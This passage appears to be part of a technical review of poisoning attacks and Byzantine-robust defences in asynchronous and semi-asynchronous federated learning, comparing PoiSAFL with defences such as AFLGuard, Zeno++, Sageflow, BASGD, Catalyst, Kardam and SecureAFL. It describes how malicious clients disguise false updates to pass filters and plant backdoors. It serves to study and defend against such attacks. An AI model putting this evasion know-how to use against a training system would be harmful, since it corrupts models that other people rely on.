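AFLGuard is the only defence that kept the drop to about 20 points or less in all five settings. It needs trusted data with the same distribution as the clients' data, and on FashionMNIST with IID data the server had almost 1,000 such images. Trusted data did not guarantee protection, since LFR and Efilter also used it in that setting and allowed drops of about 48 points. Norm clipping, which needs no trusted data, allowed a drop of 13 points there but failed completely on FashionMNIST with non-IID data.

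Pang and colleagues report that attacks generally do more harm when clients' data differ more, because honest updates then vary more. On GTSRB, however, PoiSAFL caused a smaller drop with non-IID data under four of the eight defences and a larger drop under the other four.

FLARE is the exception to PoiSAFL's lead. On CIFAR-10, five of the six earlier attacks did more damage than PoiSAFL under this defence. Even the simple attack of training on false labels lowered accuracy by 44.57 points, compared with only 1.28 under the median. Pang and colleagues explain that PoiSAFL controls how similar a false model is overall, but leaves its similarity in the second-to-last layer partly to chance. That explains why PoiSAFL is not always the most damaging attack, but FLARE also fails against false labels, so it may simply be a poor fit for semi-asynchronous training.

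Pang and colleagues gave all the attacks the same knowledge to make the comparison fair, but the earlier attacks were at a disadvantage because their malicious clients reported at their own speeds. Given how Pang and colleagues chose these clients, they would send about 22% of the updates, or roughly 270 false updates in 50 rounds, compared with PoiSAFL's 600. Part of PoiSAFL's lead may therefore come from sending more updates.

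However, speed alone does not make the attack effective. When the researchers removed the limit on loss, PoiSAFL did almost no damage under LFR, Efilter and Sageflow, even though its clients still reported every round. Without the limit on distance, it did little damage under AFLGuard.

The disguises also limit the harm each false update can do. Under Sageflow on FashionMNIST with IID data, an attacker who prepared for any defence lowered the model's accuracy by 28 points, while one who knew the defence lowered it by 79. Hiding the choice of defence helps only until the attacker discovers it. Combining several kinds of check might help for longer, because the attacker would then need all the disguises at once. None of the eight defences combines a test of similarity with a test of loss.

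All eight were designed for synchronous or asynchronous training. *FedHAN* (2025) presents a defence for semi-asynchronous training, which Pang and colleagues did not test.

### Why longer delays increase the damage

Pang and colleagues also tested maximum staleness values of 3, 6 and 9. PoiSAFL did more damage when updates could be older, which they attribute to the greater variety among honest updates making false ones harder to detect.

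But longer delays also increase the attacker's share of the updates, because the honest clients report less often while the malicious ones continue to report every round. If the honest clients' processing times are spread evenly from 1 to the maximum, the same calculation as before gives these shares for 12 malicious clients out of 60:

| Maximum staleness | Equal weights | Weights divided by the square root of staleness | Weights divided by staleness |
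|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| 6 | 38% | 45% | 50% |
| 9 | 44% | 53% | 59% |

The experiment cannot separate the two causes. An experiment that kept the attacker's share constant while varying the age of honest updates could separate them.

Kang and Li's results suggest that unequal client speeds do not always help an attacker. They ran four attacks on FedBuff without a defence. Twenty of the 100 clients were malicious, chosen at random and given no extra speed. When the clients' speeds were made more unequal, three of the four attacks did less damage on FashionMNIST. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 65.9% to 84.5%. The fourth attack had little effect in either case.

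### How plausible the attacker is

Controlling 20% of the clients is a strong assumption for a phone system. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker who directly manipulates updates could realistically control at most 0.01% of the clients in a system with thousands to billions of them. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so 20% would mean 200 million phones. They estimate that each device would cost about $25 to buy, or $5 billion in total. An attacker who instead broke into existing phones could probably make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

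In their experiments, when the server used a plain average, 0.01% malicious clients lowered accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4% to 73.4%. With robust aggregation, even 1% malicious clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. These experiments used synchronous rounds and older attacks, so they do not rule out a greater effect from PoiSAFL. But at the speeds in PoiSAFL's set-up, reporting every round multiplies the attacker's share by at most 2.5 with equal weights and by about 4 if the server divides weights by staleness, so a group this small would remain small.

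With only 60 clients, the simulation is closer in size to a group of hospitals or banks. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this kind of attack unlikely in such groups, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. A network of sensors may be more exposed, since a single manufacturer could have supplied a fifth of the devices.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider 1–10% malicious clients realistic. They also object to attacks that need extra computation, because a malicious client may miss the round while preparing a false update. Pang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming fast hardware. Their largest model was ResNet18, a fairly small image network, so one powerful machine could plausibly prepare 12 false updates per round. This would be much harder for a large language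 model.

A sudden increase in speed could also reveal the attacker. If a sensor has reported every six rounds for months and then starts reporting every round, the server can notice the change without examining the updates. Pang and colleagues suggest limiting how many updates of each staleness level the server uses, but warn that this could reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

Some systems do not let a client report every round. Meta's Papaya, for example, replaces each phone after one update, so a fast malicious phone would have to wait until the server selected it again. It could still pass off its poisoned updates as late ones, but it would not gain extra influence from its speed.

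PoiSAFL's assumption that the attacker can see how often every client takes part matters less than it seems. The attack uses this information to find the maximum staleness, which the attacker could usually learn from its own clients. With 12 malicious clients chosen as in the paper, there is about a 90% chance that at least one belongs to the slowest group.

It is harder to judge whether the results apply beyond images. Chen and colleagues tested six attacks of a different kind, which make a model misbehave only on inputs with a hidden trigger. Their tests included random participation and unequal devices and connections. Three of the attacks remained weak on Texas100, a tabular dataset, while several were still effective on images and text. They also found that an attack's success could vary a lot between rounds, and recommend averaging it over the last tenth of training. Pang and colleagues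 report only the final accuracy, so it is unclear how steady the damage was.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators and found that 11 had no built-in defence against poisoning, so an attacker on those 11 would not need to disguise false updates.

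## Checking late updates against trusted data or other updates

A server that applies each update as it arrives cannot use a median to filter out harmful updates, because the median of a single update is the update itself. Taking the median of the last five arrivals does not solve the problem, because one malicious client may have sent all five, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta point out in *Zeno++* (2019).

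Lateness also makes honest updates look like outliers. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2/2$, so the gradient equals $w$. If the weight has fallen from 2.5 to 1 since a slow client started training, that client reports a gradient of 2.5 while up-to-date clients report 1, even though all of them are honest and may hold the same data. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, argue that the unavoidable noise from late updates makes poisoned updates hard to recognise.

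To check an update, the server needs something to compare it with. It can compute its own update on a trusted dataset, or wait until it has updates from several clients.

### Zeno++: checking the direction

In Zeno++, the server computes a gradient $g_s$ on its trusted data. When a client's gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of $g_s$, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a huge one. It accepts the rescaled gradient $g$ if

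$$\eta \langle g_s, g\rangle - \rho \lVert g\rVert^2 \ge -\eta\epsilon$$

The first term estimates how much a step along $g$ would lower the loss on the trusted data. The constant $\rho$ penalises large steps, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Because $g$ and $g_s$ have the same length, only the angle $\theta$ between them matters:

$$\cos\theta \ge \frac{\rho}{\eta} - \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}$$

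With the paper's settings ($\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.002$, $\epsilon = 0.1$), the largest angle allowed between an update and $g_s$ is close to a right angle when $g_s$ is long. When $g_s$ has length 1, the cosine of that angle only has to be at least −0.08. When $g_s$ is shorter than about 0.31, every update passes, but the server has already shrunk the update to the length of $g_s$.

Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ accepted updates the average squared slope is at most of the order of

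$$\frac{F(w_0) - F(w_*)}{\alpha\sqrt{\eta}\,T} + \frac{\sqrt{\eta}}{\alpha}\left(k^2 V_1 + V_3 + \epsilon\right)$$

Here $w_*$ is the best model, $k$ is the maximum age of $g_s$ in steps, $V_1$ is an upper limit on the squared length of gradients, and $V_3$ measures how far the trusted data's gradient is from the true one. The bound holds without any limit on the clients' delays or the number of malicious clients.

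The paper concludes that the error vanishes in long training if $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. But the theorem requires $\rho$ to be at least proportional to $\alpha\sqrt{\eta}$. With a fixed $\alpha$, $\rho/\eta$ therefore grows as $\eta$ shrinks, until the required cosine exceeds 1 and no update can pass. Shrinking $\alpha$ along with $\sqrt{\eta}$ avoids this, but then the second term of the bound no longer vanishes.

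The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 2,500 of the 50,000 training images as trusted data and the rest spread randomly over ten clients. Malicious clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten. With four malicious clients, Zeno++ learned only slightly more slowly than undefended training without an attack. With eight, it learned more slowly still but kept improving, while undefended training failed. Training on the trusted images alone gave poor results, so the clients' updates contributed to learning.

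However, the server rejected about half of the honest gradients, even though all clients had the same kind of data. It would probably reject a larger share from a client with unusual data, because that client's gradients agree less with the server's. The paper does not measure this.

### AFLGuard: checking the distance

AFLGuard tests direction and size together. The server accepts a client's update $g$ if

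$$\lVert g - g_s \rVert \le \lambda \lVert g_s \rVert$$

and then applies it without rescaling. Fang and colleagues gave the server 100 trusted examples and recomputed $g_s$ every ten steps. They suggest that a company such as Google could collect such data from its employees.

The table shows test error on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, eight of them malicious. Half of the trusted images came from a single class.

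| Attack | No defence | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 41% | 26% |
| Gradients reversed and multiplied by ten | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Attack designed against AFLGuard | 90% | 82% | 36% |

AFLGuard also performed much better when the trusted data did not resemble the clients' data. In the following MNIST test, a balanced trusted dataset would take 10% of its examples from each digit.

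| Share of trusted data from one digit | Zeno++, no attack | AFLGuard, no attack | AFLGuard, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% error | 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| 80% | 55% | 6% | 10% |
| 100% | 88% | 11% | 12% |

Zeno++ collapsed even without an attack, which shows that a direction test can reject updates from honest clients whose data differ from the server's. In this experiment the server's data were unusual, but the same mismatch arises when the server's data are typical and a client's are not.

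AFLGuard's tolerance depends on its threshold $\lambda$, which Fang and colleagues chose using another 200 clean examples with the same class distribution as the clients' data. A server with only a skewed trusted dataset could not tune the threshold this way.

### What a distance threshold lets through

In the single-weight example, the server's own gradient is 1 and the late honest client's is 2.5, a distance of 1.5. To accept the client's gradient, the server must set $\lambda$ to at least 1.5. But it would then also accept a gradient of −0.5, which is the same distance from 1 and moves the weight away from the minimum.

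| $\lambda$ | Gradients the server accepts | Late honest gradient of 2.5 | Share of malicious updates that cancels the honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Rejected | Cannot cancel them |
| 1.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Accepted | 67% |
| 1.8 | −0.8 to 2.8 | Accepted | 56% |
| 5 | −4 to 6 | Accepted | 20% |

The last column assumes that honest gradients average 1 and that malicious clients send the most harmful value the server accepts. Training then stops when the share of malicious updates reaches $1/\lambda$. A smaller share only slows training. For example, with $\lambda = 1.5$ and 20% malicious updates, the average gradient is $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ instead of 1.

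Fang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1.5$ or 1.8, depending on the dataset. When they tried 0.5 on MNIST, the error was high because the server rejected many honest updates. At 5, the error was high under two of the five attacks, including the one designed against AFLGuard.

Unusual data create the same conflict even when no client is late. Suppose a client's data concern something absent from the trusted dataset, so its update is at right angles to $g_s$. Its distance from $g_s$ is then greater than $\lVert g_s\rVert$, and the server can accept it only if $\lambda$ is above 1. Any such $\lambda$ also accepts some updates that point directly opposite to $g_s$. Zeno++ would reject the reversed gradient of −0.5 as long as $g_s$ is long enough for the tolerance not to matter, but it might also reject the unusual client's update.

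The theory behind AFLGuard does not cover the thresholds in the experiments. For a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere), IID clients and trusted data from the same distribution, Fang and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\lVert w_t - w_* \rVert \le (1-q)^t \lVert w_0 - w_* \rVert + \frac{4\eta\Gamma(\lambda+1)}{q}$$

for any number of malicious clients. The count $t$ can include only accepted updates, since the model does not move when the server rejects one. The second term is an error that remains after long training. The factor $\Gamma$ shrinks with the square root of the number of trusted examples, so four times as many examples roughly halve it.

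The bound is useful only if $q$ is positive, which by its formula requires the threshold $\lambda$ to be below $2\mu/(\mu+L)$, where $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. This limit is at most 1. A threshold above 1 could not give such a guarantee, because a malicious majority could then move the model backwards. The evidence that AFLGuard works well at thresholds of 1.5 and 1.8, and relatively well against PoiSAFL, is therefore only experimental.

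### Sageflow: checking what the model predicts

Park, Han and colleagues, in *Sageflow*, use trusted data to test each client's model instead of comparing updates. The server changes the global model at fixed intervals and sorts the models that have arrived into groups with the same staleness. Within each group, it makes two checks:

1. It measures how uncertain a model's predictions are and discards the model if their average entropy is above a threshold. With ten classes, entropy is 2.30 if the model considers all classes equally likely, and 0.54 if it gives one class 90% and splits the rest evenly.
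2. It averages the remaining models with weights proportional to $m_k / \ell_k^{\,\delta}$, where $m_k$ is the client's number of examples, $\ell_k$ is its model's loss on the trusted data and $\delta$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\delta = 1$, a model with a loss of 5 gets a tenth of the weight of one with a loss of 0.5.

The server then combines the groups, giving less weight to older ones, and mixes the result with the current global model.

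The two checks catch different attacks. When malicious clients sent a shrunken and reversed copy of their weights, the resulting models made uncertain predictions, but their loss was not unusual. Models trained on false labels made confident predictions but had a high loss.

In the main experiment, the server selected 20 of 100 clients per round, four of them malicious. Updates arrived zero, one or two rounds late at random. The server had 2% of the training images, about twice as many as one client had. The table shows accuracy when malicious clients sent $-0.1$ times their weights. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

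| Defence | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sageflow | 85.2% | 63.8% |
| Geometric median, waiting for everyone | 70.0% | 17.2% |
| Geometric median within staleness groups | 73.6% | 10.0% |
| Geometric median, ignoring late updates | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Sageflow's two checks with FedAsync | 66.4% | 53.0% |

Ignoring late updates was disastrous because it leaves fewer updates to compare, and malicious ones can then outnumber honest ones in some rounds.

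Park and colleagues tested honest clients with unusual data, giving each client only two classes. The honest models had low entropy because their predictions for those classes were confident. The loss check is less favourable to such clients, since a model that has drifted towards two classes has a high loss on trusted images of the other eight. Every honest client had this disadvantage, so their relative weights changed little. If most clients had all ten classes and one slow client had two, the slow client's update would lose weight for both its high loss and its age.

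The convergence bound contains a term for the weight and loss of the malicious models that pass the entropy check. The bound doesn't limit the size of this term, so it describes how the checks help but doesn't guarantee that they work.

### BASGD: a median across buffers

Trusted data can be hard to obtain. Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, warn that storing training examples on the server raises the risk of privacy leaks and may cause legal problems. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) combines a filter with robust aggregation and a small server dataset that need not match the clients' data closely. This makes suitable data easier to obtain, but the server still has to hold some.

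Yang and Li's method, BASGD, compares clients with each other. It assigns every client to one of $B$ buffers, and the server averages the gradients within each buffer. Once every buffer has at least one gradient, the server takes the median of the $B$ averages for each model weight, uses these medians to update the model by one step, and empties the buffers. Clients do not wait for this step, because the server returns the latest model as soon as they report.

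A malicious client can corrupt only its own buffer, however often it sends updates. This removes most of the advantage that PoiSAFL's attackers gain by reporting in every round. To tolerate $r$ malicious clients, the server needs $B = 2r+1$ buffers, so that most buffers remain uncorrupted. With 15 clients and five buffers, for example, the server can tolerate two malicious clients, but three in different buffers can control the median even though they are only a fifth of the clients.

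More buffers mean longer waits, because the server cannot take a step if all the clients in one buffer are slow. BASGD therefore has a timer. When it runs out, the server discards the stored gradients and spreads recently reporting clients evenly over the buffers.

Slow clients with unusual data can lose all their influence. Suppose one of the 15 clients reports a gradient of 1 for some weight and the others report 0. The average in its buffer of three is 1/3, and the median of the five buffer averages (0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/3) is 0. A plain average over all clients would have been 1/15. The convergence proof requires that heavily delayed honest clients and malicious clients together number at most $r$. The proof also leaves an error that grows with the differences between clients' data.

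Other researchers got conflicting results when they tested BASGD. Fang and colleagues measured its error on CIFAR-10 at 47% without an attack, compared with 26% for undefended training. The error rose to 90% when malicious clients reversed their gradients. Cox and colleagues, who compared BASGD with Catalyst, found that BASGD withstood such an attack.

### Catalyst: acting on the first 2f + 1 updates

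Cox and colleagues designed Catalyst to compare updates quickly and still use slow clients' work later. To tolerate $f$ malicious clients, the server waits for $2f+1$ updates computed on the current global model, at least $f+1$ of which are honest. Each client can send only one update per model version, so a fast attacker cannot fill this set with its own updates. The server then groups the updates by direction, keeps the largest cluster, shrinks unusually large updates and averages those that remain.

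When a late update arrives, the server compares it with the earlier updates that started from the same model version. Staleness therefore does not make it look unusual. If it passes, the server adds it to the next global model:

$$w_{t+1} = \bar w_t + \sum_i \frac{1}{t-i}\cdot\frac{n_i}{N}\,\eta\,(\bar w_i - w_i)$$

Here $\bar w_t$ is the average of the accepted fast models, and $\bar w_i$ is the average of the accepted late models that started from $w_i$. $N$ is the number of clients, and $n_i$ is the number that sent late updates for version $w_i$. The paper has a minus sign before the sum, which is presumably a mistake because it would undo the late clients' work.

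This formula gives slow clients very little weight. With 40 clients and $f = 10$, each of the 21 fast clients has a weight of 1/21 per round if the server accepts all their updates. A client that is always four versions late has a weight of $1/4 \times 1/40$ and reports only every fourth round, so its influence is about 1/30 of a fast client's, even before the factor $\eta$ shrinks it further. In the experiments, the server ignored updates more than four versions late.

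Waiting for $2f+1$ updates also leaves fast clients idle. With exactly $2f+1$ clients, Catalyst is as slow as synchronous training. If the malicious clients send nothing, the honest ones must supply all $2f+1$ updates, so the system needs at least $3f+1$ clients to continue training.

Cox and colleagues tested Catalyst on 40 clients and measured accuracy after a fixed time. In the runs with an attack, ten clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten.

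| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync | 62.1% | 10.0% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| BASGD | 66.9% | 82.0% | 42.8% | 39.3% |
| Catalyst | 89.4% | 92.0% | 64.6% | 68.7% |

Catalyst did better under attack than without one, probably because the server waited for 21 updates when it expected ten malicious clients but only two when it expected none, and averaging more updates makes training steadier. BASGD's number of buffers also rose from 1 to 21.

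The researchers also compared Catalyst with a version of an older defence, FLAME, that ignores updates after the first $2f+1$. Catalyst did better when $f$ was small relative to the number of clients, because this version of FLAME then ignores many slow clients. The researchers did not report accuracy for particular classes. The clients' speeds also differed only mildly, so a client that took twice the average time would have been five standard deviations from the mean.

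The clustering step can also fail when honest clients have different data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that most guarantees for robust aggregation assume that honest updates lie close together, which they rarely do in practice. With $f = 10$, the 11 honest updates might split into clusters of six and five, so ten identical false updates would form the largest cluster. Requiring a cluster to contain more than half of the updates would keep the server from choosing the false ones, but it would then find no cluster to use.

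### AsyncFilter: comparing updates of the same age

AsyncFilter, which Kang and Li presented at the Middleware conference in 2024, works on top of a buffered server such as FedBuff. It keeps a running average of the updates at each staleness level and gives every update a suspicion score that grows with its distance from the average for its level. It then sorts the scores into three clusters. The server uses the updates with low scores, rejects those with high scores and holds the middle ones for later. In the main experiments, the server waited for 40 of 100 clients and ignored updates with a staleness of 20 or more.

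The middle cluster is meant to protect honest clients with unusual data. When Kang and Li used only two clusters, the server rejected too many legitimate updates, and accuracy was lower under all four attacks they tried. But the server always rejects the highest-scoring of the three clusters, even when every client is honest. Without an attack, this lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 53.4% on CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10) and from 86.5% to 85.3% on FashionMNIST. It did not lower accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

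The filter was very effective on CINIC-10 with 20 malicious clients. The table also includes a test on FashionMNIST with extremely uneven data.

| Attack | CINIC-10, FedBuff | CINIC-10, AsyncFilter | Very uneven FashionMNIST, FedBuff | Very uneven FashionMNIST, AsyncFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD: reverses the direction of training | 10.0% | 49.2% | 10.0% | 30.7% |
| LIE: makes many small changes | 26.3% | 53.2% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
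| Min-Max: stays within the largest distance between honest updates | 17.3% | 56.8% | 31.8% | 41.6% |
| Min-Sum: as Min-Max, with summed squared distances | 51.3% | 52.3% | 73.7% | 69.0% |

On the very uneven data, filtering lowered accuracy by 3 and 4.7 percentage points under the two least damaging attacks, probably because rejecting honest but unusual updates hurt accuracy more than rejecting false ones helped. Kang and Li did not repeat this test without an attack, which would have directly measured the accuracy lost by rejecting honest updates.

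None of the experiments on these six defences made a client's delay depend on its data, and most drew delays at random. A filter could therefore remove a class that only slow clients hold while overall accuracy stays high, as over-selection did in the experiments of Hard and colleagues.

### Four of the defences in one test

In *SecureAFL*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Zeno++, AFLGuard, Sageflow and BASGD against ten attacks. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10 under some of these attacks, with 50 clients, ten of them malicious.

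| Attack | No defence | BASGD | Sageflow | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 29% | 28% | 23% | 25% |
| Reversed signs | 48% | 42% | 58% | 33% | 37% |
| Random noise | 80% | 81% | 83% | 33% | 37% |
| Min-Max | 84% | 88% | 85% | 34% | 39% |
| Adaptive | 86% | 89% | 81% | 32% | 37% |

Zeno++ did slightly better than AFLGuard here, but Fang and colleagues found the reverse. The trusted data probably explain much of the difference. Gao and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from all the clients' data, which suits a direction test, whereas Fang and colleagues took half of theirs from one class.

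Sageflow's poor results may be due more to the setting than to the method. Gao and colleagues classify it as a defence that handles one update at a time, although Park and colleagues designed it for groups of updates. When a group contains only one model, that model receives the group's entire weight whatever its loss, so the loss check has no effect.

Trusted data gave less protection against backdoors, which rely on a hidden trigger. In one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker succeeded on 54% of the targeted images under Zeno++ and 26% under AFLGuard. Clean trusted images do not contain the trigger, so they cannot reveal how a model responds to it. Gao and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to expect trusted data that closely match the clients' data, and their defence instead compares each update with the client's earlier ones.

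## Checking late updates against each client's history

A server without trusted data can compare each update with the same client's earlier ones. An honest client's gradient changes mainly because the model has changed, so a large change in the gradient after a small change in the model is suspicious. *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in Kardam, which it describes as the first asynchronous training algorithm to tolerate malicious clients.

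### Kardam: how fast gradients change

For every client, Kardam tracks the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{prev}} \rVert}{\lVert w - w_{\text{prev}} \rVert}$$

where $g$ and $g_{\text{prev}}$ are the client's last two gradients, and $w$ and $w_{\text{prev}}$ are the models on which it computed them. For the loss $w^2/2$, the gradient equals $w$ and the ratio is always 1. A more sharply curved loss gives a larger ratio.

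When a new gradient arrives, the server computes a similar ratio for it. The server measures how much the gradient differs from the last one applied, which usually came from another client, and divides that difference by the length of the last step. To tolerate $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, it accepts the gradient only if this ratio is no larger than the $(n-f)$-th smallest of the clients' own ratios.

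Suppose the last step used a gradient of 1.1 and moved the weight from 1.1 to 1.

| New gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Honest and fresh: 1 | 1 |
| Honest but late, computed when the weight was 2.5: 2.5 | 14 |
| Fresh but reversed: −1 | 21 |

The test catches the reversed gradient, but the late gradient looks almost as bad. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter will reject honest clients that are much slower or much faster than the rest. Kardam also reduces the weight of the late gradients it accepts. With one of the tested reductions, $e^{-0.2\tau}$, a gradient with staleness 12 keeps 9% of its weight.

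In a test with ten honest clients and $f = 3$, Kardam discarded 19.6% or 27.9% of the gradients, depending on the discount. When three of the ten clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten, Kardam rejected all of their gradients. Damaskinos and colleagues do not report how many honest gradients it rejected in that test.

Other tests of Kardam gave much worse results. Xie and colleagues found that under the same attack it rejected nearly 99% of the honest gradients too, and did worse than training on the server's small trusted dataset alone. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* reports that with three malicious clients out of 30, Kardam rejected 51.12% of the honest gradients and 51.08% of the malicious ones, no better than choosing at random.

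Batch noise may explain part of this. Kardam divides a new gradient's difference by the length of a single step, while a client's own ratio covers all the steps between two of its reports. The same random difference between two batches therefore has a larger effect on the new gradient's ratio, which can exceed the threshold even if every client is honest.

### Limiting how often a client counts

A malicious client that reports faster than the honest ones can send many updates in a row. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that a single malicious client can prevent convergence if there is no limit on delays or on how many successive gradients the server accepts from one client. Without such limits, the server might receive updates only from the attacker for as long as the attacker chooses.

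Kardam's frequency filter therefore checks the last $2f$ accepted gradients and the new one. It rejects the new gradient if any $f$ clients would account for more than $f$ of these $2f+1$. This means no client may appear twice, because a client with two gradients and any $f-1$ others would account for $f+1$. With $f = 3$, any seven accepted gradients in a row come from seven different clients, so at least four of those clients are honest.

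The limit also reduces participation bias, but it makes the server discard many gradients. Suppose six honest clients need one minute per gradient and four need ten. Without a limit, the server applies 6.4 gradients per minute, and the slow clients supply 6% of them. If any seven consecutive gradients must come from different clients, at least one in seven must come from a slow client, since only six are fast. The server then applies only 2.8 gradients per minute, with 14% from slow clients, and discards more than half of those it receives.

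The share of honest gradients rejected rises quickly with $f$. In the test with 30 clients, setting $f$ to 14 meant that 29 gradients in a row had to come from different clients, and the frequency filter alone rejected 85% of the honest gradients.

Xie and colleagues object that a malicious client can fake its identity, which would defeat any per-client limit. A server that relies on clients' histories must therefore verify who sent each update.

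### SecureAFL: one vote for every client

SecureAFL, the defence of Gao and colleagues, compares a client's update only with that client's previous one. If client $i$ computed its new update on model $w^{t-\tau}$ and its previous one on $w^{\varphi}$, the server calculates

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert g_i^{t-\tau} - g_i^{\varphi} \rVert}{\lVert w^{t-\tau} - w^{\varphi} \rVert}$$

It accepts the update if $\lambda_i$ is at or below the 80th percentile of the ratios it has calculated so far for all clients.

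This version does not penalise lateness itself. If the late client in the example sent 4 when the weight was 4 and now sends 2.5, its ratio is $1.5/1.5 = 1$, like everyone else's. The filter can catch sudden changes and exaggerated updates, but not a client that is consistently wrong. A client that reverses every gradient sends −4 and then −2.5, which also gives a ratio of 1, and one that always sends the same false gradient has a ratio of 0.

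The server therefore never applies an accepted update directly. It works out what every other client would probably send now and takes the median:

1. The server calculates the reporting client's ratio and accepts or rejects its update.
2. For each of the other $n-1$ clients, it estimates a current update from the client's history.
3. For each model weight, it takes the median of the estimates and, if it accepted the new update, that update as well.
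4. It takes a step along these medians and sends the new model to the client that reported.

If client $k$ last sent $g_k^v$, computed on model $w^v$, its estimated update is

$$\hat g_k^t = g_k^v + H_k^t\,(w^t - w^v)$$

The matrix $H_k^t$ describes how the client's gradient changes when the model changes. In the example with loss $w^2/2$, it is 1. If the client last sent 2.5 and the weight has since fallen from 2.5 to 1, the estimate is $2.5 + 1 \times (1 - 2.5) = 1$, which equals the true gradient. If the server wrongly took $H$ to be 0.5, it would get 1.75. For a neural network the full matrix is too large to compute, so SecureAFL approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates curvature from recent changes, using those of the last three rounds.

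Like ACE, SecureAFL stores gradients from every client, but it adjusts old gradients to the current model and takes a median instead of a mean. Each client contributes at most one value to the median, however often it reports, which removes most of the benefit of being fast.

A fast attacker could still manipulate the filter, because the server adds every update's ratio to its list, even if it rejects the update. With only honest clients and stable ratios, about 20% of updates fail the test. If an attacker sends half of all updates, with ratios near zero, the threshold falls and 40% of the honest updates fail. Gao and colleagues did not test this, because their simulation draws all clients equally often.

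### Results on five datasets

Of Gao and colleagues' ten attacks, five are meant to make the model worse in general and five are backdoors. In the main tests, the attacker controlled 20% of the clients, knew the defence and could see every client's updates. The table shows test error without an attack and under an adaptive attack. The other defences in the comparison are Kardam, BASGD, Sageflow, Zeno++ and AFLGuard.

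| Dataset | No attack, no defence | No attack, SecureAFL | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, best other defence | Adaptive attack, SecureAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 12% | 12% | 90% | 33% (Zeno++) | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 23% | 86% | 32% (Zeno++) | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43% | 43% | 94% | 83% (Zeno++) | 56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61% | 58% | 60% | 63% (Kardam and BASGD) | 62% |

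SecureAFL needs no trusted data, yet it came close to Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 and did much better on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, the adaptive attack did no harm even without a defence, so that result is of little use for judging defences. The Min-Max attack raised the error on that dataset to 98% without a defence, while SecureAFL kept it at 60%. On Udacity, a driving dataset on which the model predicts a number, the adaptive attack raised the typical error from 0.17 to 0.33 without a defence, and SecureAFL kept it at 0.17.

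SecureAFL's advantage was clearest against backdoor attacks. On CIFAR-10, the five attacks succeeded on 1–10% of the targeted images under SecureAFL, compared with 17–32% under AFLGuard and 37–54% under Zeno++.

Gao and colleagues also raised the share of malicious clients on FashionMNIST from 10% to 40%. At 40%, SecureAFL still had the lowest error and backdoor success of the methods they compared. Their convergence proof requires most of the clients whose updates or estimates enter the median to be honest.

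Removing parts of SecureAFL on FashionMNIST showed that it needs all of them:

| Version | Error, no attack | Error, Min-Max | Error, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| Mean instead of median | 12% | 35% | 35% |
| No estimates, only accepted updates | 17% | 87% | 90% |
| No filter | 16% | 90% | 90% |
| Estimates only | 41% | 45% | 63% |

The last version never uses the updates that arrive. One new update among 50 can barely move a median, so the jump from 12% to 41% suggests that this version also stopped refreshing the clients' histories. If so, the jump shows how quickly estimates lose their value without new updates.

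### When a round contains mostly malicious clients

A small group of clients can have a malicious majority by chance, even if most clients in the system are honest. The median of that group's updates is then useless as a defense. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) study this problem in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, for synchronous training where each client takes part in a round with probability $p$.

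In the experiments, five of 25 clients are malicious. With $p = 0.5$, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about one round in 2,200. With $p = 0.1$, this happens in about 7% of rounds, so it is almost certain to occur within the first hundred.

Their method, DeMoA, takes its robust average over all clients, using remembered values for those that are absent. What it remembers is each client's momentum, a running average of its gradients. Momentum also helps against attackers who make many small changes that a server could mistake for batch noise, because averaging reduces the noise that hides them. After a first round with everybody, client $i$'s momentum changes as follows:

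$$m_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\alpha p)\, m_i + \alpha\, g_i & \text{if the client takes part} \\ (1-\alpha p)\, m_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

With 25 clients, the server always compares 25 vectors, of which five are malicious, no matter who happens to take part.

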